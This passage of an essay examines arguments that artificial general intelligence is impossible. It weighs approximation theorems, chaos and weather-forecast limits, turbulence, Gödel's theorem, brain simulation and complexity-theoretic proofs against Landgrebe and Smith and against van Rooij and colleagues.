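*A* and *b* scale and shift the inputs, the same nonlinear function σ transforms each result, and *C* adds the transformed values together. For any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded set of inputs *K*, and any tolerance ε > 0, some network of this form stays within ε of *f* everywhere on *K*, as long as σ is not a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, from what an agent perceives to what it does, then some network approximates it as closely as one likes.

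Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem and conclude that the size and form of networks are not the bottleneck. They point out three restrictions. The theorem does not show that training on finite data will find the right network. It covers only fixed functions on bounded sets, whereas the natural world is open and changing. It also assumes there is a stable function to approximate.

They are right about training. The theorem gives no method for finding *A*, *b* and *C*, and people who cite it as evidence that AGI is coming are overreaching. We can learn how well training works only by trying it.

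The restriction to bounded sets also matters, because a network can be very accurate inside its training range and badly wrong outside it. Suppose σ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged, so that the network's graph consists of straight pieces. Between −10 and 10, 224 pieces are enough to match the sine curve to within 0.001. Beyond its last bend, however, the network's graph continues in a straight line, while the sine curve keeps going up and down.

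But an open world can have bounded inputs. A camera with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness produces images from the same finite set whether it points at a teapot or an animal unknown to science. The animal's picture may still lie far from all the training pictures, which is the problem of distribution shift again.

Whether a function is stable depends on what counts as its input. No fixed function can map the question "Who is the prime minister?" to the right answer, because the answer changes after elections, but a function that also takes in that morning's newspaper can stay the same for decades. No learner, human or machine, can keep up with a change in the rules if nothing in its input reveals the change. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If so, something in what people perceive and remember,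 or in how evolution has built them, must make this possible. Whether engineers can find it remains an open question.

### Uses that nobody could list

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), by the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, makes a different argument about novelty. It starts from *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer to an agent with goals. An engine block is meant to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corner can crack a coconut. Nobody could list all its uses or deduce one from another. Its use as a paperweight, for example, does not imply that it can crack a coconut.

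They also argue that an algorithm can work only with the objects and properties in its *ontology*, the categories its programmers gave it. It can combine these in vast numbers of ways, like Lego bricks, but it cannot make new kinds of pieces, as a child with scissors and sticky tape can. So it cannot discover a new use for anything. Since general intelligence requires this, they conclude that AGI is impossible for any system equivalent to an ordinary computer. Landgrebe and Smith argue similarly that a model covers a fixed list of variables and fails when a new one appears in the world.

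The premise about lists is convincing, but it proves less than it seems to, because a program can come up with a use that is on nobody's list. The 26 letters of the alphabet are a fixed ontology, and they are enough to spell out every use of an engine block that anyone will ever put into English. Roli and colleagues would call this mere combination. But people see new things all the time with a fixed set of light receptors, so a signal can carry information about a new variable in the world without gaining a new variable itself.

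They even explain how a program could work out that an engine block can open a coconut. It would need to know that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They think this doesn't count, because someone must have put the knowledge in. But none of these facts is about opening coconuts with engine blocks. They are common knowledge, and a model trained on a large library would come across each of them many times.

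They also consider whether deep learning is an exception to their argument, since these networks find patterns that nobody specified. They answer that the designers still choose the variables and the measure of success. This is true, but a measure such as "the coconut is open" leaves the method to the machine. They reply that a robot would then have to stumble on several correct steps in a row, with no sign that it was getting closer, so it could succeed only by luck. Robot engineers know this problem well. It looks like a technical limit, because the difficulty is how long the search takes, and a robot can shorten the search by using general knowledge to try the likelier things first.

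Near the end of their paper, Roli and colleagues concede that a formal model can always be extended to include a behaviour that didn't fit, although this process never ends. A learner that can keep extending its model doesn't need a complete list, but it does need new things to arrive slowly enough, as in Blanchard's theorem.

They also argue that because a living thing makes and repairs itself, some things are good or bad for it, and it can choose its own goals. In their view, an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and nothing matters to it. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) uses this contrast to argue that artificial "agents" will never be proper agents. A commenter in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, objects that the internal history algorithms supposedly lack is just memory,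 and that language models have plenty of it in their weights and in the text they are working on.

The commenter is right that a program's output can depend on its stored state as well as its latest input. But memory is different from self-repair, and no language model makes its own parts. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman haven't shown, however, that a machine must make its own parts to cope with the world. A machine that found new ways to achieve goals people had given it could meet the coping half of Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI. The three researchers also limit their conclusion to AI that runs on ordinary computers, and leave open what engineers might one day build out of living cells.

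### The number of possible conversations

Landgrebe and Smith write that speakers in a conversation keep creating new contexts and changing their intentions. Any remark can lead in many directions, so recordings cover almost none of the possible conversations, and a model trained on them has learned from an unrepresentative sample.

The arithmetic supports their argument. If each remark allows only 20 sensible replies, there are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible conversations of 30 remarks. The largest training sets contain about 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ words. Even if every word were a whole conversation, the training set would cover less than one in 10²⁴ of them.

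But learning from samples doesn't require seeing every possible case. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose two 20-digit numbers, and a child who has done a few hundred sums can multiply any such pair, given enough paper. The bound on the spam filter's error depends on the number of samples and the number of candidate rules, not on the number of possible emails. Opinion pollsters rely on the same fact when they question 1,000 people to learn about a country of 80 million, though those 1,000 must be typical of the population.

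The argument must therefore rest on conversations changing, but much of that change appears in the model's input, which includes everything said so far. When a speaker moves from complaining about the trains to confessing something about a marriage, for example, the shift is in the text. It is harder to account for changes that the text doesn't record, such as those in tone of voice or those that come from something the speakers did together last summer. Microphones and longer records would supply some of this information.

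People also talk to a machine differently from how they talk to each other, a kind of distribution shift that email sorting shares only in part. They test it, give it orders and tell it things they would not tell a friend. If a model were trained only on conversations between people, its inputs would therefore differ from its training data from the first day of use, partly because of its own replies. Developers deal with this by also training on conversations with the machine, and they have to keep collecting new ones as people's habits change.

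## Chaos, turbulence and how far ahead anything can be predicted

A forecast can fail even when the rules are fixed and perfectly known, because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. In a chaotic system, a small measurement error grows until the forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. The time this takes is called the prediction horizon. Landgrebe and Smith often cite the weather and turbulent fluids as systems that mathematics cannot model. Both are chaotic, and scientists have studied them long enough to know fairly well what chaos prevents.

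### The horizon formula

Let δ be the error in the starting state. In a chaotic system a small error grows exponentially, so that after a time *t* it is δ*e*^(λ*t*). The growth rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and the error doubles every (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ. Let Δ be the error at which the forecast becomes useless. The forecast reaches its horizon when δ*e*^(λ*t*) = Δ, which gives

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

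Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so that λ is 0.347 per day. If the starting temperatures are wrong by 0.1 degrees, and an error of 5 degrees makes the forecast useless, then Δ/δ is 50 and the horizon is about 11 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend it by 20 days, to about 31, because a thousand is about 2¹⁰, or ten doublings. Another 20 days would require instruments a million times more precise than the original ones.

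More precise measurements extend this limit, but only logarithmically. The limit is technical in the sense that the formula gives no maximum forecast time, although the precision required soon becomes absurd.

How much chaos matters depends on how far ahead a task needs predictions, compared with the prediction horizon. The French astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that the solar system is chaotic too. An error of 15 metres in the earth's position today grows to about 150 metres in 10 million years, and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the earth to the sun, in 100 million years. Landgrebe and Smith count the planets as a logic system, and they are right on the timescale of a space mission.

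### Lorenz's finite limit

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a three-equation model of chaos that follows the horizon formula. In 1969 he argued that the real atmosphere is harder to predict than the model, because it contains movements of every size, from storms a thousand kilometres wide to small eddies inside clouds, and errors in the small ones grow much faster.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and ignores all differences within a box. Suppose this model gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes brings smaller eddies into the model, but if errors in these double twice as fast, the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. However often one repeats this, the horizon never passes

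7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ...) = 14 days.

The factor of a half is a simplification. In the standard theory of turbulence, which the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in 1941, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. On that theory, each halving of the boxes adds 63 per cent as much time as the one before, and the total is about 19 days. If eddies of all sizes took equally long to turn over, every halving would add another seven days and there would be no limit. Lorenz's conclusion therefore depends on how much energy the atmosphere's small movements contain.

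Lorenz (1975) wrote in *Climatic Predictability* that errors in the smallest movements reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After about a day they have caused errors of roughly one degree and one metre per second in the large-scale weather, and these double every three days. At that rate, one degree would become 16 in 12 days, but growth slows as errors get large, and Lorenz put the absolute limit on prediction at a few weeks.

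Physics-based simulations are consistent with this. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran ICON, a German weather model, with smaller and smaller errors in its starting state. The horizon lengthened as the formula predicts until they had cut the errors to a tenth of today's level. Each further cut gained less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

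If the atmosphere works like this, no forecaster with imperfect measurements can get past the limit, even in principle. But nobody has proved that the limit follows from the equations of fluid motion, and its exact value depends on how large an error one accepts.

### A test with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that forecasts the world's weather in six-hour steps. They chose 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first with two-day forecasts and then with progressively longer ones.

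The adjusted starting states reduced the squared error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the adjustment to 32 days. These forecasts of large-scale weather remained useful for 27.5 days and had some skill for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because the method requires data on the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim offered them as proof that suitable starting states exist. They argued that if a model can follow the real weather for a month from some starting state, the atmosphere is probably predictable for at least that long.

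However, the adjustments may make up for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting errors in the measurements. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same starting states to another neural network, Pangu-Weather. Its squared error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

Another problem, raised by Selz and Craig, is that such networks do not reproduce the butterfly effect, the fast growth of tiny errors behind Lorenz's limit. Selz and Craig tested six AI weather models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement error. In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. In some of the AI models, the differences grew only slowly. In others they grew fast, but the growth came from numerical noise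 and was unrelated to rain. In two of these, the fast growth disappeared when the models ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

We cannot learn much about a limit that the butterfly effect causes from a model that lacks the effect. Vonich and Hakim reasonably answered that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the same model. But each starting state contains millions of adjustable numbers, so a good match might be partly an accident of fitting them.

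In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting states, separately for each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got by adjusting the starting states. A correction with just 1,536 adjustable numbers removed 71 per cent of the error at day ten. So a forecast that matches the real weather does not show that its starting state was right, since changing the model works about as well. Vonich and Hakim now say they don't know where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins, and that this casts doubt on their earlier 30-day result as evidence of a longer limit. About two weeks is still the best estimate of the limit.

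### AI weather forecasting in 2026

The missing butterfly effect seems to do no harm in everyday forecasts, because ordinary measurement errors are large enough to swamp it. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures for forecasts up to two weeks ahead, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Leading forecasting centres are putting AI models into daily use, and *AICON* (2026) describes one of them. These models are still poor at forecasting extremes beyond anything in their training data. They also depend on physics-based models to combine observations into the global states used to train them and to start their forecasts.

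Developers train today's neural network weather models on about 40 years of data. Scientists once had good reasons to think this could not work, including one estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. That estimate applied to forecasting by finding a past day almost identical to today and copying what happened next, not to all learning from weather records. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how one state leads to another, and they can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere.

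Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the missing butterfly effect and the accurate forecasts have the same cause. They trained 12 networks of the same design on an artificial system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them about seven times more accurately than the network trained on all the data. They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, where the version with a one-day time step gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the version with a one-hour step for only 2.0. They think a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small movements but not their fast-growing errors.

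Landgrebe and Smith demand models that cover the whole system, but a model that leaves out most of the atmosphere's detail can predict large-scale weather a few days ahead better than a fuller one. However, the missing detail may partly explain why these models do badly on unprecedented extremes.

Some things remain predictable beyond the horizon. Lorenz distinguished predicting the order in which atmospheric states occur from predicting their statistics, such as how doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would affect the climate. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. Within the horizon, forecasters estimate probabilities by running a model about 50 times from slightly different starting states. Palmer describes how relief agencies use these probabilities to send food and medicine before a storm arrives.

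### Turbulence and the Navier–Stokes equations

The equations for a flowing liquid date from the nineteenth century. For a fluid with velocity *u*, pressure *p*, density ρ and viscosity μ, the Navier–Stokes equations are

ρ(∂*u*/∂*t* + *u*·∇*u*) = −∇*p* + μ∇²*u* + *f*, and ∇·*u* = 0.

The first equation is Newton's law that mass times acceleration equals force. The forces are differences in pressure, friction within the fluid and any outside force *f*, such as gravity. The second equation is the condition that the fluid's volume does not change. The term *u*·∇*u*, which describes the flow carrying itself along, makes large eddies break up into smaller ones.

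Whether a flow is turbulent depends mainly on its Reynolds number, Re = ρ*UL*/μ, where *U* is its typical speed and *L* its typical size. Direct simulation calculates every eddy, so its grid must be fine enough to capture the smallest ones. These are smaller than the whole flow by a factor of about Re^(3/4), so the grid needs about Re^(3/4) points in each of three directions, or Re^(9/4) in all. The number of time steps also grows as Re^(3/4), which makes the total computation proportional to Re³. A flow with ten times the Reynolds number therefore takes a thousand times as much computation.

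Water moving at one metre per second through a pipe two centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 20,000. The Reynolds number for an airliner's wing at cruising speed is around 40 million, 2,000 times as high. By this rule, directly simulating the flow over the wing would take about eight billion times as much work as simulating the flow in the pipe.

At Reynolds numbers that computers can handle, direct simulations agree well with laboratory measurements. This is strong evidence that the Navier–Stokes equations are right and that engineers lack computing power, not a model. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that equations too demanding to solve are not an adequate model of a wing. But engineers average over the small eddies, check the results in wind tunnels, and build aeroplanes that fly. Turbulence is therefore a weak example for Landgrebe and Smith, whose argument is about missing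 models. It is a problem like chess, while the brain may be more like the burned letter, since nobody has found its equivalent of the Navier–Stokes equations.

Until 2026, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow under the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a singularity can occur. An internal AI system produced the proof, which comes with a version for the proof checker Lean. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their solution is a vortex that spirals in towards a point, speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

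Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but controversial. The vortex needs a smooth outside force, which the official statement of the problem allows. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* explains that the force was designed to produce the singularity, whereas mathematicians mainly wanted to know whether a fluid can develop one by itself. On 20 November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page proof that it can. The next day, Faisal's *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) reported that they had not yet released a numerical calculation on which the proof depends.

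No real fluid reaches infinite speed. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but fluids consist of molecules, so the equations stop being accurate long before the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's proof therefore shows that a good model fails for a very unusual flow. It doesn't affect weather forecasts or aeroplane design, and it doesn't settle whether Lorenz's two-week limit follows from the equations, because that limit concerns ordinary turbulence.

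### How chaotic is a brain?

The horizon formula would also apply to a chaotic brain. Nobody has measured λ for a whole human brain, but if small errors doubled every tenth of a second, recording every cell a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast of the brain's exact state by one second.

Researchers dispute how chaotic a healthy brain is. Some of the best evidence for strong sensitivity to small disturbances comes from rats. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that when a neuron fires one extra spike, the brief electrical pulse it uses to signal, it causes about 28 more spikes in the neurons it connects to. A disturbance that multiplies like this soon changes the exact timing of spikes throughout the surrounding network. Christine Skarda and Walter Freeman argued in 1987, from recordings of rabbits' olfactory systems, that the brain needs chaos because it helps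 an animal form a response to a new odour.

There is also evidence of stability. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into single neurons from a rat's cortex. The neurons fired at the same moments each time, to within about a millisecond. A network of reliable neurons can still be chaotic, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. In 2022 Daniel Toker and colleagues found that slow electrical activity in the waking human cortex stays close to the border between stability and chaos, and moves away from it under general anaesthesia.

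The answer may depend on what one is trying to predict. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies on how often neurons fire rather than on the exact timing of each spike. If so, a forecast could get nearly every spike wrong and still correctly predict what a person will say, much as a weather model can predict a storm without tracking its eddies. But very small differences may decide some choices, such as which of two equally good words comes to mind first.

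People are quite predictable in some ways. A bus driver in Leeds will almost certainly still speak English next year and will probably still dislike the same colleague. But nobody can predict what the driver will be thinking at noon on a given day next March. Much of that will depend on events outside the brain, so even a perfect record of the brain would not be enough. If the brain is chaotic, an imperfect record would not be enough even if the driver were shut in a quiet room.

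Chaos therefore rules out long, detailed forecasts of one particular brain. It does not stop the brain from working, since a brain can think without predicting its own future state. An emulation of the driver with a slight error in its starting state would soon have different thoughts from the original. This matters for copying one mind exactly, but not necessarily for making a mind of the same kind.

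## Whether cognition is uncomputable or too hard to compute

Chaos limits forecasts of a particular brain, but two other barriers would matter more if they applied to thinking itself. Some problems are uncomputable, so no program can solve them, however much time and memory it has. Others are computable but intractable, so even the best programs would take impractically long on large cases. If coping with the world required solving either kind of problem, AI would face a limit in principle.

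### What the halting problem rules out

No program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this limit to many other questions about what programs do. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it ever outputs the number seven, or whether it computes the same thing as some other program. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes the theorem among the results it collects.

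These theorems concern machines with unlimited memory. A computer with *N* bits of memory has only 2^*N* possible states. If it is still running after 2^*N* steps, it must have repeated a state, so without new input it will loop forever. In principle, one can therefore find out whether any real computer will halt by running it for that many steps. But with just 300 bits, this could take 10^90 steps, so the halting problem for real machines is computable but can take too long to solve.

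There is no sign that people can decide halting in general either. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Anyone who could tell whether any given program halts could settle the conjecture, but mathematicians have worked on it since 1742 without proving or disproving it.

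### Gödel's theorem and the argument of Lucas and Penrose

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a program can check any proof. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that if such a system includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then some true statement of arithmetic has no proof in it.

A version of this follows from the halting problem. Suppose a system could prove every true statement of the form "program *P* halts" or "program *P* never halts", and no false ones. A computer could then decide whether any given program *P* halts by going through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found a proof that *P* halts or that it never halts. No program can do this for every *P*, so a system that proves no false statements of this form must leave some true ones unproved.

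Gödel's own example for a system *F* is a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove this statement". If *F* proved *G*, *G* would be false, and Gödel showed that *F* would contradict itself. So if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, and *G* is true.

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 and 1994 argued from this that minds are not computers. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to some system *F*. Then *F* cannot prove *G*, but the mathematician can follow Gödel's proof and see that *G* is true. The mathematician can therefore do something *F* can't, so the two are not equivalent. The same argument applies to any other system. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) still lists it among the main challenges to the computational theory of mind.

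The standard reply is that the mathematician has not seen that *G* is true. Gödel's proof shows that *if F is consistent*, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove this conditional too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician would have to know that *F* is consistent. But *F* is assumed to describe all of the mathematician's own reasoning, and nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege thought the axioms of *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* were sound until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so a mathematician who was such a system could believe their reasoning was consistent, as Frege did, but could not prove it.

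Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, so we should consider what they would accept after enough checking. Correcting mistakes is good evidence that their method is sound, but it doesn't prove that they have found every mistake. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a related point with the joke sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas cannot consistently assert it, though everyone else can see that it is true, and nobody concludes from this that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

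Penrose's conclusion is also narrower than "machines cannot think". The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) that Penrose allows that cognition may be some kind of computation, but not one an ordinary computer could do. If neurons did use unknown physics for this, engineers might one day build devices that used it too. A machine could also run a village shop, or prove the theorems that AI systems now prove, without certifying its own consistency.

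### Simulating a brain from the laws of physics

The Church–Turing thesis, from the 1930s, holds that a computer can calculate anything a person with pencil and paper could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in Deutsch's strict sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. An ordinary computer can still calculate a quantum computer's behaviour to any desired accuracy, but it may take exponentially longer.

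Landgrebe and Smith set out in three steps the argument that critics base on this principle.

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws determine how it changes. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over a time *t* according to *U*(*t*) = e^(−i*Ht*/ħ), where *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies of all the particles and the forces between them, and ħ is a constant of nature.
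3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this process as accurately as one likes. So there is no barrier in principle to simulating a brain.

One of Landgrebe and Smith's three answers is that the principle is a conjecture, and that modern physics doesn't support it because its models are very incomplete and mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. The principle is a conjecture, since mathematics alone cannot prove a claim about the physical world. But a single process whose outcome no computer could approximate would refute it, and nobody has found one. Physics also isn't very incomplete about the kind of matter in a brain. The quantum theory of electrons and light predicts the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion. Large molecules are a problem because the equations are too hard to solve, not because the theory is incomplete.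 In any case, Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is impossible, and the lack of a proof that brains can be simulated doesn't establish that.

They also answer that nobody could fill in the formula. Doing so would require *H* and the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, along with everything around the brain that exchanges energy and information with it. Their case is even stronger than they make it if the aim is an exact copy. Describing the quantum state of *n* particles that each have two basic states can take 2^*n* numbers, which for 300 particles is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from reading out the unknown state of a single system in full, because measuring it disturbs it. Engineering will therefore never produce a written record of the exact quantum state of a living brain.

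Thinking very probably does not depend on this much detail. Water molecules in the brain jostle one another trillions of times a second, so their exact positions are soon lost. For some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool a patient to around 20°C and stop blood flow for up to half an hour. The brain's electrical activity stops, but most patients wake up with their memories and personality, so whatever stores these must survive both the loss of electrical activity and the reshuffling of the molecules. At a workshop on brain emulation held by Sandberg and Bostrom, most participants guessed that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between the firing of neurons and the chemistry inside them. A brain has up to about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Even with a thousand numbers for each synapse, a description would need a hundred million times fewer numbers than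 there are particles in the brain.

Landgrebe and Smith's best reply would be that nobody has the right equations at the level of cells. Physicists know the equations for the particles but can't use them to model a brain. Equations for the cells would be useful, but most are unknown. Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, and decades later nobody could reproduce the worm's behaviour from it. But the missing equations are a gap in knowledge, and no theorem rules out finding them. Landgrebe and Smith's comparison with the halting problem therefore fails, because no program that solves that problem exists, whereas they deny only that anyone could find a program for the brain.

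Their remaining answer is that even an exact simulation of a brain would be just one run of a non-ergodic system, not a model that predicts an open environment. This is true, but a living brain is also just one run, and it copes with an open environment. An exact simulation that received the same signals from the world would, by definition, cope just as well. Their answer is a valid objection to using the simulation to predict what the original person will do next year, but AGI does not require that.

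### What no device inside the universe can predict

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved a limit on prediction that holds whatever the laws of physics are (*Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, Scientific American). Measuring, predicting and remembering have the same form, in which someone sets up a device, poses a question about the universe, and gets an answer. Wolpert calls anything that does this an inference device. Both a set of bathroom scales and a person can be inference devices.

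In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position and velocity of every particle and could calculate the whole future. In his proof, Wolpert puts this intellect inside the universe and asks it, in effect, "Will your answer to this question be no?" The intellect can't answer correctly, however much data and computing power it has, because answering yes would mean that its answer is no, and answering no would mean that its answer is not no.

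A similar problem arises when two devices are each built to predict the other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player could predict the other perfectly before choosing, both would win every round, which is impossible.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who comments in the same article, thought it had always been fairly obvious that being part of the universe limits one's predictions about it, but that this was worth spelling out. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that later researchers extended Wolpert's work to show that nobody can completely model the universe from within. This matters little for AGI. The theorem rules out a machine that knows everything, but people manage under the same limit.

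### The Ingenia theorem

The argument from intractability starts with how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million steps. If the number of steps grows exponentially, for example as 2^*n*, a problem of the same size would take an exascale computer 40,000 years.

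The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. The solution to a large sudoku is easy to check but seems hard to find. If P equals NP, some algorithm could quickly solve enormous sudokus, break modern encryption and automate theorem proving (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Most experts think that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

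van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that learning to behave like a human is intractable in this sense. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they assume that cognition is a form of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of every learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. The data are pairs (*s*, *b*) from a distribution D, where *s* is a situation in *n* bits and *b* is something a person might do in it. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than *K* bits, that satisfies

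Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of those a human might show in situation *s*, so |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a random guess is right. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some power of *n*. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them right, and situations are 1,000 bits long, a program that is right 50.1 per cent of the time could pass. Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some power of *n*.

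The argument that even this is intractable uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of samples of *n*-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and the task is to decide which of two statements is true, given a promise that one of them is. The first is that an efficient program of at most *k* bits always gives the right label. The second is that no program of at most *k* bits is right with a probability above ½ + 2^(−*n*^*a*), where *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *n* is 1,000 and *a* is ½, the amount added to ½ is about one in three billion. Hirahara (2022) proved the underlying result, that learning programs of limited size is NP-hard, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

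The proof then goes as follows.

1. Suppose Ingenia has a learning method that works in polynomial time.
2. Give it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably find one that beats chance. With a success rate of one in a thousand, 5,000 attempts fail altogether less than 1 per cent of the time.
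5. If no program of that size beats chance noticeably, the best one will fail the test.
6. So the test solves Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

The contradiction in the last step depends on the unproved assumption that randomised programs can't solve all NP problems in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which computer scientists write as NP ⊄ BPP. The assumption has to cover randomised programs because both the procedure and Hirahara's proof use random samples. It implies that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved the converse. Nearly all experts believe both statements.

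van Rooij and colleagues conclude that matching human behaviour in realistic situations would take an astronomical amount of time and data. Any AI that companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human only until someone tests it properly. They also say that one can't escape by modelling language, vision and reasoning separately, because a tractable way of building the pieces and joining them together would be a tractable way of building the whole.

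### Every distribution, or the human one?

Guerzhoy first raised his objection to this proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The argument starts with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but step 2 requires the method to work on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour very well might fail on those samples, and then there would be no contradiction. The proof needs a method that works for *every* distribution from which a program can draw samples efficiently, and it shows that no such method exists, provided the assumption holds.

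Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rest of the proof stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. It would also show that a program can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

It is easy to construct a distribution that nobody can learn, such as random strings labelled using a good cipher with a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute each label quickly, but a learner without it can do no better than guess unless it breaks the cipher. Human behaviour, however, is highly structured. People's sentences mostly follow a grammar, and their chess moves follow the rules of chess. A learner suited to such patterns can succeed where a universal one would fail.

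van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains hard cases of its own, since a person with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, including a cipher. Guerzhoy answers that the data could include what the person writes down along the way, which may make the learning much easier. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody can learn the result, but that says nothing interesting about intelligence.

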